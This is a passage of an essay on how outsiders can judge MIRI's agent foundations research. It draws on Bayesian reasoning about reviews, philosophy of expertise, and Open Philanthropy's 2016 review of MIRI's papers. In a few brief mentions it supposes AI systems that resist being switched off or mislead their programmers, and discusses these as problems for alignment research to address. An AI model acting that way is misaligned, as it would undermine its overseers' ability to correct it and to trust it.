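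These are ordinary teaching mistakes, and they make poor communication a more believable explanation than Lewis allowed. But Soares also said they showed he hadn't "sufficiently clarified several concepts" in his own head. MIRI described its research as an effort to become less confused, so a critic could fairly count this against the research as well as the teaching.

Soares also offered reasons to expect an unusually large gap. He said MIRI had thought about these problems for over a decade, had ruled out many obvious approaches, and chose topics that looked unimportant or hopeless to academia and industry. It also specialized in "high-quality nonstandard formal intuitions", which he believed had put it ahead of others in understanding the alignment problem. Understanding the research took the equivalent of several university courses, and there was no textbook. He therefore found the failure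 to convince Dewey only moderately surprising, and he expected that MIRI could raise Open Philanthropy's opinion of its work with more and better communication.

That last expectation matters most for the charge, because it could have turned out false. Soares was defending the weak claim, that outsiders need time and help. Lewis's phrase about a mystical tradition fits the strong claim much better.

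### How much a poor review should count

Lewis and Soares's underlying disagreement was about how surprising the poor reviews would be if the research were good. Soares had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he gave external reviewers only an 8% chance of thinking *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* was good on its own, and a 20% chance for *Inductive Coherence*. He concluded that the papers were weak evidence about the quality of MIRI's technical work. But a low chance of praise isn't enough to support that conclusion, which also depends on how likely the same reviews would have been if MIRI had made no progress.

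Bayes' theorem combines the two numbers:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A person's prior odds are the probability they give to progress before reading a review, divided by the probability they give to no progress. Someone who gives progress a 30% chance has prior odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the review if there has been progress, divided by its probability if there hasn't. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds the person should hold after reading the review.

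Suppose outsiders would dismiss the work 90% of the time and praise it 10% of the time, whether or not it contained progress. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for both dismissal and praise, so neither should change anyone's mind. Someone who thinks outsiders' criticism carries no information at all therefore can't consistently cite a logician's praise as evidence of progress.

A more moderate view is that outsiders are poor judges but not useless ones. To put invented numbers on it, suppose a reviewer writes a poor review with probability 0.80 if there has been real progress and 0.95 if there has been none. The likelihood ratio of a poor review is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The likelihood ratio of a good review is 0.20/0.05, or 4. If the reviewers judge independently, someone who starts at 30% should end up here:

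| Reviews | Probability of real progress |
|---|---|
| One poor | about 26.5% |
| Five poor | about 15% |
| One good | about 63% |
| One good and four poor | about 46% |

On these numbers, insiders are right that a single poor review means little, since about eight are needed to cancel one good review. But five poor reviews are enough to halve the probability.

Reviews from people who get more help should also count for more. If the weak claim is true, months of study with a good guide ought to make real progress much easier to see. Suppose a reviewer with both still writes an unfavorable review with probability 0.40 if there has been progress and 0.90 if there hasn't. One such review lowers the probability of progress from 30% to 16%, almost as far as five ordinary ones. Lewis saw Dewey as this kind of reviewer. Soares answered, in effect, that Dewey had the months of study but not the good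 guide. That answer is reasonable once, but it becomes less convincing if the next reviewer gets a better explanation of the research and still sees no progress.

Several poor reviews are weaker evidence against progress if the reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose that, if there has been progress, there is a 50% chance that every available reviewer has some habit that hides it, such as grading papers by the difficulty of their proofs. Each reviewer writes a poor review 95% of the time with the habit, the same rate as if there had been no progress, and 65% of the time without it. The average is still 80%, so a single poor review is as strong evidence as before. But five poor reviews now lower the probability of progress only to about 20%, because the habit could explain all of them at once. Further poor reviews could never lower it below about 18%.

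Insiders who suspect a blind spot therefore have a real argument, but it should lead them to look for different reviewers. If the problem is that logicians look for hard proofs, philosophers and alignment researchers with other approaches may not do the same. If insiders argue instead that every possible reviewer has the blind spot and can lose it only by joining the field, they return to the strong claim that only insiders can recognize progress. They would then have to disregard outsiders' praise as well as their criticism.

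### One excuse and a series of excuses

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim belongs to empirical science only if it rules out something we could observe. He complained that the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory explained human behavior too easily. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove something to themselves. Similarly, no review could count against the strong claim if its defenders treat dismissal as the normal reaction of people who don't understand the work and praise as a sign that someone finally does.

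Popper's test applies to the claims that the theorems amount to progress and that their definitions fit real agents. It doesn't apply to the theorems, since Popper never required mathematics to be tested by experiment.

Even for those claims, explaining away one failure can be reasonable. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, pointed out that scientists rarely abandon a good theory after one failure, and often shouldn't. In the 19th century, Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was responsible and calculated its position, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that spot. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory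 of gravity.

Both planets were first proposed to protect Newton's theory from observations that seemed to contradict it. Lakatos therefore judged a whole research programme by what such proposals led to over time. He called a programme progressive if they led to new predictions, some of which succeeded, and degenerating if they only explained the latest failure.

Soares's excuse, that he had explained the work badly, could have proved right or wrong. It implied that a better explanation would win over some people who had been unconvinced, which is the kind of prediction Lakatos wanted. MIRI had several other plausible excuses available: the papers weren't suited to the reviews, there was no textbook, and good ideas look obvious in hindsight. Lewis would have had a much stronger case if MIRI had gone through several rounds of review, found a new reason each time, and never predicted correctly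 whom the next explanation would persuade. But in 2016 he was looking mainly at one major round.

### What a theory of agency has predicted

A correct, surprising prediction can also validate a theory without reviewers. In a written conversation in late 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who was then working on AI governance, argued about whether any theory of agency had made one.

They were discussing expected utility theory, in which an agent gives each outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, multiplies the number by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. An agent that values every dollar equally would give up a guaranteed $5 for a 10% chance of $100, which it values at $10. Yudkowsky expects any AI that can solve many new kinds of problem to choose among plans in roughly this way, and much of his pessimism about alignment rests on this expectation.

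When Ngo asked for successful predictions, Yudkowsky said there weren't many, because common sense usually made the same predictions already. The theory implies that people want some things more than others, and that someone who loses a source of income to a new regulation will look for a way around it, but people expect this without the theory. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. He counted this as a real success, since without evolution organisms might just as well have wanted to roll down hills, but it never impresses anyone who finds it obvious.

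Ngo agreed that a theory deserves some credit for explaining what we already know. But people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they have already seen, and he thought testable predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. Evolutionary theory had explained many familiar facts and also produced plenty of new predictions, and he expected the same of any theory as deep as Yudkowsky believed this one was. Yudkowsky replied that there were only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that people who refused to draw conclusions from them would rely on some other theory without admitting it. He added that he was less confident than he would be about thermodynamics.

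Yudkowsky is right that old facts can be strong evidence. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, but it still supported his theory because the theory had no adjustable part he could have tuned to match. Expected utility theory is much more adjustable when people apply it to living things. If a man turns down money to keep his honor, we can say he values honor more than money, but we could have explained the opposite choice just as easily. Predictions made in advance matter more when a theory is this adjustable.

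In the discussion that followed, Ngo said that being asked how expected utility theory is wrong about AI felt a little like being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. Money flows only metaphorically, he said, and he wanted predictions because they help distinguish metaphors from exact ideas. Yudkowsky objected that Ngo was holding a mathematical tool to the standards of an empirical theory. He said nobody asked Newton to prove that calculus was powerful before using it on the planets. Yudkowsky thought it was better to ask how we know that a given system comes close to the abstraction. This is a good distinction, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence. Newton could compare his calculated orbits with the observed ones, and someone has to make a similar comparison for AI systems.

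Wentworth tried to make a real prediction about bacteria. They can often turn one nutrient into another and back again, which usually wastes energy. He predicted that at any given moment, one could assign each substance in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that uses up more value than it produces. If a reaction broke this rule, he expected biologists to find that it did something useful they had overlooked. One participant complained that this let the theory survive whether or not the rule held. Wentworth answered that if biologists looked for such a use and found none, it would be "a very big strike" against the theory.

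Like the prediction of Neptune, this excuse tells people where to look. Even if confirmed, though, it would only modestly support the theory, because a biologist could predict from natural selection that cells use resources sparingly without thinking about utility, and a bacterium is very different from a machine that can plan. Wentworth hadn't seen any data on whether the prediction was true, but he had shown that an insider could turn their intuitions into a claim that a laboratory could check.

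A later conversation in the series shows how difficult this was for Yudkowsky's own views. When Ngo asked whether he had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence, he answered, "not especially that come to mind". He didn't think his model of the future should give him such predictions, except in rare cases. Ngo and Yudkowsky then looked for an experiment whose results they would predict differently. Ngo suggested having people at the 10th percentile of intelligence study an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky thought the comparison unfair, because GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks. He suggested having people read a thousand online arguments about inflation and then write their own. They also considered mathematics, but both expected AI to master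 it before science, so their predictions didn't differ there either.

Two of Yudkowsky's other beliefs made his view harder to test. He thought that real science passes from mentor to student in "rare lineages", while universities turn out papers that merely sound scientific. An AI that wrote papers good enough to pass peer review would therefore not have proved him wrong, and Ngo remarked that this made tests harder to find. Yudkowsky also had ideas about how to build general AI that he wouldn't describe. He thought that revealing them would be dangerous if they were right, and that he couldn't build a sound argument on them if they were wrong. Both beliefs may be sincere and even correct, but they still remove evidence that an outsider could have used.

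In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky defended theories that can't predict when things will happen. It is a dialogue about a company called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated, which has so far paid its investors high returns. A character called the Epistemologist thinks the company is a fraud that will eventually collapse, but admits that it might attract enough new money to last another two years. The company's Spokesperson triumphantly calls this theory unfalsifiable.

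The Spokesperson is wrong. Frauds of this kind pay out until they fail, so another payment is about as likely from a fraud as from an honest business and is little evidence either way. By the same reasoning, someone can believe that advanced AI will be dangerous without being able to predict the next few years of products. But investors who suspect a fraud can demand to see the accounts before it collapses and check whether the company owns anything that could earn such returns. The critics of agent foundations are asking for something like those accounts.

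### Theory without experiments

Altair's *Agent foundations* gives the fullest argument for why the field might not need experiments. In most sciences, he writes, people observe something and look for the laws behind it. With AI we already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and of learning algorithms, and want to know what they will produce. He believes that what we know already determines the answers to his questions, just as axioms determine whether a conjecture is true. He claims only that a few decades of life, plus a lot of discussion with other researchers, supply enough experience of agents to work out the answers, not that someone could do so from birth in an armchair.

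His comparison with computability theory rests partly on history. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered the theory, because nothing in Archimedes' experience would have suggested a computing machine to him. But he thinks people in Charles Babbage's day could have, long before transistors existed. He also says that Alan Turing worked out the theory without experiments, in order to build better computers.

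Commenters challenged the history. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical method could decide which statements are provable. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident of his version. The correction barely affects his argument about experiments, since Turing still didn't use any. But it weakens the comparison, because Turing had a precise question, and mathematicians could check that he had answered it. They could also compare his definition of computation with Alonzo Church's, which looked nothing like it, and Turing proved that the two picked out exactly the same functions. Agent foundations researchers are still looking for their central definition, so they don't yet have a similar agreement to cite.

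The most popular reply to the essay came from an anonymous critic, who thought that computation might be an unusually tidy subject. People remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that didn't. The critic argued that we can distinguish the two only by checking them against reality, and that a researcher who can't imagine a relevant experiment has "precisely zero means of ever determining that your theories are inappropriate". Researchers can already study human beings and cheaply run experiments on existing AI models. To the critic, a theory of agency that explains nothing about either seemed unlikely to be right about the first really powerful AI, which may well be just as messy.

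The commenter aysja answered that thinking had produced many of science's most important concepts, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, information theory and Turing's machines. Aysja added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop doing them. The critic replied that experiments had later refined or confirmed these theories, and that discarding bad ideas is what experiments are for. Both can be right about the history. A theorist may reasonably work for years without an experiment, as long as the theory eventually faces a test that could show it to be wrong.

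Altair accepted that condition. His comments on *Agent foundations* are much easier to reconcile with ordinary science than the essay itself. He explained that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality, and that he worried constantly about whether his assumptions were realistic. He didn't yet have a theory that made strong claims, but once he did, he would look for concrete ways to apply it.

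Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, whose critics say physicists chose a subject where nobody can test them. Altair answered that he wanted a theory that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked for examples, and said the field's persistent failure to connect its ideal models to real systems made him doubt that the models were relevant. Cole Wyeth, who works on related theory, replied that he had correctly predicted one ability of language models, but he called this "very loose" support for his wider view.

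The same complaint appears in *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a more recent post whose author had studied French philosophy at college. It compares the field to the work of Jacques Lacan, a psychoanalyst who filled his books with graphs and equations that made his ideas look exact without making them testable. It warns that theories piled on other theories become "castles in the sky". Some readers objected that the post accused the field of being both too vague and too formal, and one listed much work that didn't fit the comparison. Logical induction is an obvious example, since its paper states its assumptions and proves what follows from them.

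One reader who broadly agreed with the post had a more specific objection. Since 2014 the field had been developing mathematics that was supposed to apply to any agent, and since 2022 there had been machines that could at least imitate agents, yet hardly anyone was checking whether ChatGPT reasons like a logical inductor. If it does, the theory has its first real example, and if it doesn't, researchers could learn why not. This objection also weakens Yudkowsky's 2021 remark about having only natural selection and humans to learn from.

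Another reader defended the field on the grounds that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. The reader argued that studying today's models because they are available would miss what we need, which is a theory that applies to systems we can't yet observe. But such a theory can first be tested on systems whose behavior we already know. If it covers all agents, it should cover the ones we have. If it covers only superintelligent ones, it needs a stated threshold at which it starts to apply.

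Altair had been doing this research for a little over three years when he wrote his essay, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more to reach a theory he could test. That is a short time for basic research, and outsiders have no good reason to treat those years as failures. But he gave no date by which the lack of such a theory should count against the approach, so outsiders will have to choose their own.

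## The view that informed outsiders can judge well enough

In a 2017 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dewey, who then led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work, explained the doubts that had surprised Soares in 2016. He accepted that outsiders can miss the point of MIRI's research. But he thought that able researchers from nearby fields would recognize good work often enough for their opinions to count, and few of them had been enthusiastic so far.

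### Dewey's argument

Dewey agreed with much of MIRI's case. He thought existing theories of ideal reasoning, including AIXI, were unsatisfying in most or all of the ways MIRI said they were. He and his colleagues had tried to write down detailed arguments for the research, but he fell back on a simple one, that without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason, people will make many mistakes in designing one, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. Soares called this a decent summary. As an example of a small early mistake with lasting effects, he cited a 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes.

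Dewey's first doubt was whether the research would apply to real AI. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an ideal reasoner had helped anyone predict, explain or fix the behavior of an actual system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this much weaker than MIRI's claim. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had, and that probability theory and Pearl's causal models were better examples of basic theory that people use in AI.

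His other doubt came from how AI researchers had responded. He expected a reasonable number of them to recognize good basic science of AI, even in an unfamiliar style. He also expected them to take an interest in anything that applied to the systems they were building, but few had become advocates.

Dewey thought outside researchers showed little interest in MIRI's work partly because they hadn't understood it or because MIRI's position outside academia had put them off, but he had two reasons to doubt that this explained most of it. First, the academics who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy had generally described the papers' questions, conclusions and intended link to AI risk accurately, and some had found one of the papers novel and impressive. He would have expected vaguer and more dismissive reviews from people reacting to MIRI's style. Second, other topics MIRI had proposed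 did catch on. Researchers and students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. The center's founder, Stuart Russell, had made the alignment of AI with human values a central theme of his work.

The accurate descriptions are weaker evidence than Dewey supposed. They show that the reviewers understood what was in the papers, but Soares's complaint was that the papers left out how the questions had arisen. The success of corrigibility is better evidence, because it came from the same organization, with the same writing habits and lack of academic standing. But the comparison is imperfect, because it is easy to understand why an AI might resist being switched off, while understanding the self-trust problem requires Löb's theorem.

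Dewey called the assessment of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers probably his most important evidence on this point. He had talked with them at much greater length than with the academics. One commenter noticed that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favored an approach based on it, and worried that they shared a blind spot. Another answered that probably nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and moved away from it. A blind spot common to machine learning researchers can't easily explain his opinion, since he had once thought MIRI's approach worth working on.

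### What the probabilities assume

Dewey gave about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI by the time anyone could build advanced AI. He assumed that the research was already highly mature and that people had done relatively little other alignment research.

He lowered the figure to about 10% once he took other research into account, and he considered this the number that mattered for decisions. He preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he based largely on Christiano's writing. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. He was about 75% confident that other research of this kind was more promising than MIRI's. A commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because it had received less than a tenth as much public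 discussion, so fewer people had found its problems.

Both figures assume that the research matures, so neither is the probability that MIRI would succeed. Someone who gave it a one in three chance of maturing in time would reduce the 10% to about 3%. The figures are also forecasts of usefulness, and provide little information about the quality of the work so far. Much of Dewey's confidence that the research would apply came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't resemble the machine learning of 2017, so anyone who expects it to resemble today's systems has reason to give lower figures.

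Dewey also counted the insiders' own confidence as evidence. He considered MIRI's researchers thoughtful, and wrote that it would be a mistake to think there was only a 1% chance that their views were closer to the truth than his. He could give their confidence weight without understanding everything they saw in the research, but he didn't treat their judgment as final.

### The decision theory exception

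Dewey then described the argument against his own reasoning that he found most convincing. Part of MIRI's research concerns how an agent should choose when other agents can predict its choice or are copies of it, as with the programs that read each other's code in the prisoner's dilemma. He was "pretty sure" this work was a very significant step forward for philosophical decision theory, but it had won far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected for work that good.

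He based his high opinion of the work mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who he knew had seriously evaluated it. He also relied partly on the absence of good objections, and a little on his own assessment, which he would have discarded if the other evidence had pointed the other way. He decided that the work was good and that few philosophers had taken it up because of social dynamics and poor communication. He had mostly rejected the same explanation in the case of AI researchers.

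He defended the difference by saying that he had no comparable group of careful evaluators who admired the rest of the research. His technical advisers had looked closely at it and were unconvinced. It is reasonable to give more weight to the judgment of the few people who have studied something than to that of the many who haven't, and he did so consistently.

But the rule weakens one of his main arguments. If good work can go almost unnoticed by a whole profession, a lack of advocates is weak evidence about the work's quality. Suppose Dewey initially thought that good research of this kind would lack advocates 40% of the time, and poor research 95% of the time. A lack of advocates would then lower a 30% probability that the research was good to about 15%. If the decision theory case persuaded him that the 40% figure should be 75%, the probability would fall only to about 25%, and his case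 would depend almost entirely on four advisers.

A commenter who worked in machine learning made this problem worse. He thought the AI community's reaction was uninformative because the community wasn't paying attention to MIRI's work, and that philosophers would naturally be more receptive because they already studied decision theory. If he was right, philosophers mostly ignored the work despite having more reason to be receptive, so it would not be surprising if AI researchers also ignored something valuable.

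The philosophers' favorable opinions may also deserve less trust than the advisers' unfavorable ones. Open Philanthropy asked its advisers for their opinions, but Dewey didn't explain how the philosophers came to study MIRI's work. People who spend weeks on an obscure theory without being asked have often liked it from the start.

The exception weakens Dewey's other inference, that the research is unlikely to apply to current AI, much less. Engineers have a strong incentive to adopt whatever makes their systems work better, even if they dislike its style, while philosophers have no similar incentive to adopt a new decision theory. Decision theory was also on Dewey's list of the topics in MIRI's agenda. The same research can be good philosophy and of little use to people who build AI, so his two verdicts don't conflict.

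If the philosophers were right to approve of the work, their approval is also evidence against the strong claim that only insiders can recognize progress. They apparently recognized it by studying the work seriously, without making a career of it.

### Five kinds of evidence open to a novice

Dewey was relying on other people's expertise, and philosophers have studied how to do that well. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to decide whom to believe when experts disagree: assess the issue yourself, or assess how reliable the experts are. Most philosophers have preferred the second, because experts' training gives them such an advantage on the issue itself. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to assess experts.

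Goldman began with the experts' arguments. A novice can't check "esoteric" statements, as he called them, such as the claim that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to self-trust. But a novice can watch a debate and notice whether one side keeps answering objections while the other leaves them unanswered. In the discussion under Dewey's essay, Soares wrote that MIRI often focused on failures that were easy to foresee, but Dewey pointed out that the example he gave wasn't about any particular failure. Soares replied that MIRI did have particular failures in mind, including AI systems that mislead their programmers, but expected each piece of theory to help with many of them at once. Anyone could see that the objection was fair and that Soares answered it. Neither man clearly won, however, and Goldman warns that a polished debater can look like a better expert than he is.

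Agreement among experts is trickier. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing, however many there are and however reliable the guru is. He shows this with likelihood ratios:

ratio for two agreeing experts = ratio for the first × (chance the second agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance the second agrees if it is false)

Both probabilities in the brackets assume that the first expert already believes the claim. If the second expert would agree 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the ratio in the brackets is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the second opinion adds no evidence. If the second expert would agree 80% of the time when the claim is true but only 40% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, and the second opinion makes the evidence twice as strong.

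MIRI's researchers could check one another's proofs, so their agreement that a theorem is correct is strong evidence that it is. They also agree that certain problems are deep, but this is weaker evidence, since people with such similar research taste might well have agreed even if the problems were not deep. The same reasoning applies to critics, so if ten computer scientists dismiss MIRI because a respected colleague did, their opinions together count as only one.

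Goldman's next kind of evidence is how other experts appraise the experts in question, including the credentials those experts award. Agent foundations has no degree or professional body, and much of its work has appeared outside peer-reviewed journals. Some of its researchers have strong credentials in mathematics, which are a good reason to trust their proofs but not their choice of problems. Appraisals by outsiders help more. The philosophers Dewey consulted and his technical advisers both appraised MIRI in this way, and they reached different conclusions about different parts of its work.

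A novice can also ask what the experts stand to gain. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. MIRI's researchers had their jobs and years of effort at stake. Christiano had a competing approach to alignment, and Dewey relied on him both for his criticism of MIRI and for the alternative he preferred. Statements that go against a speaker's interests deserve more trust than statements that serve them. The pessimism that MIRI's leaders expressed in 2024 is an example, because they had founded the agenda.

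Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. A novice today can't check whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. If an expert's claims keep turning out to be right once everybody can check them, novices have good reason to trust that expert's next claim. Similarly, a novice doesn't need to understand an air conditioner to see that a technician has fixed it.

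Agent foundations has produced no such repair, because nobody has used it to align an AI system. Dewey did credit MIRI with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and academics later took up its work on corrigibility. This good record of noticing problems early is a reason to listen when MIRI says that something is a problem, but a much weaker reason to believe it when it claims to have made progress on one.

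Track records would therefore be the most useful of the five, but they are also where MIRI has the least to show on the question that matters. Informed outsiders are still better placed than Goldman's novice, because they can check many of the "esoteric" statements themselves rather than relying only on signs of who is trustworthy.

### Whether agent foundations is a cognitive island

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes fields in which people need expertise to identify the experts. He calls a field "subtle" if it has no test whose result an ordinary adult could understand. Number theory is subtle because most people can't tell a good proof from nonsense, while aeronautical engineering isn't, because anyone can see that planes rarely crash.

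Outsiders can still have reason to trust a subtle field if it is linked to fields they can test. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and everyone can see that reactors and bombs work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island only if it is both subtle and isolated, meaning it has no such links. He thinks morality and art are likely examples.

Agent foundations is certainly subtle, but its theorems link it to logic and probability theory, so it isn't isolated when the question is whether a result is correct or was hard to get.

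These links don't show that the results matter for AI, though. We trust particle physics because successful engineers rely on it, whereas these links only show that agent foundations relies on logic. An astrologer who relies on astronomy may get every planet's position right, but that gives us no reason to believe the horoscope. To gain trust in the way Nguyen describes, agent foundations would need engineers who depend on its results to build working AI systems. Dewey had looked for this link but did not find it. He said that attempts to use the theory on existing AI systems would be very informative and were the most likely thing to raise his confidence in it.

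Agent foundations is therefore close to being an island on the question of whether its definitions and problems are the right ones. Nguyen calls a near-island a "cognitive swamp", and his example is high finance before the mortgage crash, which outsiders could check only with great difficulty. The term fits agent foundations fairly well. Morality may be isolated permanently, but agent foundations need not be, because a theory of agency should eventually connect to actual agents.

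Even real cognitive islands give little support to the strong claim. Nguyen argues that a complete novice can't find the experts there, but a person with partial knowledge often can. He describes an adviser who keeps raising arguments that his student hadn't thought of but recognizes as better than his own, and a friend who explains his moral intuitions more clearly than he can. In both cases, the less expert person has good reason to think that the other knows more. Similarly, a logician who had puzzled over how to assign probabilities to unproved statements could recognize that Garrabrant understood the problem better than she did.

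A serious weakness of this way of finding experts is that it depends on the judgment a person starts with. Someone whose sense of morality is badly wrong will admire the wrong people and learn to be worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that nobody in it has to be lazy or dishonest. Suppose a student finds MIRI's essays more insightful than anything in machine learning. She takes their writers as her guides, learns from them which confusions are deep, and is then even more impressed by their next paper. She may have found good teachers, but if her first impression was wrong, nothing in this process will reveal the mistake.

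A funder can make the same mistake by choosing advisers who share its confidence in machine learning. Dewey had some protection against this, because his advisers were strong researchers by traditional standards in a field where people can see whether a system works. Their record shows that they were good at machine learning, but the two sides disagree about whether it also made them good judges of MIRI's problems.

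Nguyen also argues that people on an island can't agree on a public way to certify experts, because people who disagree about the subject will also disagree about who is good at it. Lewis and Soares had a similar difficulty when they disagreed about how well Dewey understood MIRI's research, because they had no credential they could both appeal to.

### Understanding a field without working in it

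All this leaves open how well an outsider could come to understand agent foundations without doing the research. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguished "contributory expertise", which is enough to do the work of a field, from "interactional expertise", which is enough to discuss it interestingly with the people who do. Harry Collins, who wasn't a physicist, had acquired the second kind himself by spending time with gravitational wave physicists from the mid-1990s. After some years he found he was having technical conversations with them.

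Collins and Evans (2015) went further in *Expertise Revisited I*, arguing that a person who spends long enough talking among specialists, without ever doing the work, can come to understand it as well as they do for the purpose of making technical judgments. They tested ideas like this with an imitation game, in which a judge questions a real specialist and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. They used it to see whether Collins could pass as a gravitational wave physicist, though they later described their early games as a noisy and inefficient way to find out.

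If they are right, the strong claim, that recognizing progress requires years of doing the work, is false. Agent foundations should be an easy case for their view. Physicists have to build and tune detectors, and Collins learned to discuss this work without doing it. Agent foundations researchers have no such equipment, so an outsider who can take a full part in their discussions is already doing much of what they do.

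The theory doesn't support quick judgments by outsiders, however. Collins and Evans say that a specialist language contains unspoken knowledge that people learn only by spending time with its speakers, and they suspect that the ability fades without continued contact. They also warn against a "lite" version of the idea, in which people claim interactional expertise without showing that they have it. By this standard, a professor who reads a few papers for a review doesn't qualify. In their 2002 paper, they argued that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialties.

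Dewey comes much closer. He had talked with MIRI's researchers for five years, and Soares accepted his summary of their main argument. But the hundred hours that impressed Lewis included discussions among Open Philanthropy's own staff and advisers, and they add up to only about two and a half weeks of full-time work, while Collins spent years among the physicists.

Collins's long immersion let him follow the physicists' debates, but it didn't always make him a good judge of them. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational wave observatory LIGO, that it was too early to build detectors four kilometers long, because the physicists hadn't yet learned enough about noise from a 40-meter prototype. He was relying on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist. Barish answered that much of the necessary improvement would come from making the instrument longer. LIGO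 went ahead, and its upgraded detectors recorded a gravitational wave in 2015. *Expertise revisited I* describes another occasion, when Collins tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself and ended up in a heated argument with the physicists. The paper calls the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

Collins and Evans also thought that people who do a science may be better judges of its value than knowledgeable critics, although they said the opposite about art, which artists make for other people to experience. They admitted that their preference for specialists in esoteric sciences rested partly on the kind of society they wanted to live in. That preference would support letting agent foundations researchers decide which of their ideas are deep, but not whether those ideas will help make AI safe.

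*On interactional expertise* objects that Collins's category puts activists, journalists, critics and sociologists on the same level. The objection matters here because informed outsiders differ just as much. Christiano had once worked on MIRI's approach, and Collins and Evans would probably credit him with more than the ability to talk about it. They call what a scientist learns in one field and applies in managing another "referred expertise". Dewey's other advisers had at least this kind of expertise, since they knew from their own research what progress in a technical field feels like.

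A few members of a profession can acquire this understanding on behalf of the rest. *Trading Zones Revisited* describes an "ambassadorial model", in which a group sends one or a few members to spend enough time with another group to learn its language and then represent its thinking at home. Gravitational wave physicists need something like this because they have to alert astronomers to possible detections in terms astronomers can use. A computer science department could send someone to work alongside agent foundations researchers for a year and then ask her what she found. Her colleagues would need to choose her before they knew her opinion of the field, since a volunteer might go because she already admired it.

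## How outside reviewers judged MIRI's papers in 2016 and 2017

The closest thing to a proper experiment on whether outsiders can recognize progress in agent foundations took place in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Academics and Open Philanthropy's own advisers read several of MIRI's papers, and Soares wrote down in advance what he expected them to think. Much of the record is public, so anyone can compare his forecasts with the reviews.

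### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to evaluate, so it asked for five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered especially noteworthy. It asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, to learn what another new hire would likely contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano, an Open Philanthropy adviser, might have helped write.

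Four of the results were about logical uncertainty. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, both by Garrabrant and colleagues, led to the third, logical induction, which MIRI had not yet released. The fourth was *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy. The remaining paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that reasons about its own proofs. HOL stands for higher-order logic, a formal language in which computers can check proofs.

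Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano and the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each paper except logical induction. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers, though its count of reviews per paper adds up to only seven. No external reviewer saw logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Dewey, who each wrote a review. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda. Finally, the advisers and Open Philanthropy's decision-makers spent a day discussing the findings.

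Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, split the evaluation into parts that roughly match the four questions people confuse when they argue about progress. He asked the external reviewers whether the arguments were sound, whether the results were new and hard to get, and whether they improved our understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. He asked the advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda itself, and how helpful more work like this would be for AI risk. Before any reviews came in, he asked Soares to predict them. He also invited Soares to tell him if the exercise was a waste of time and to suggest something better.

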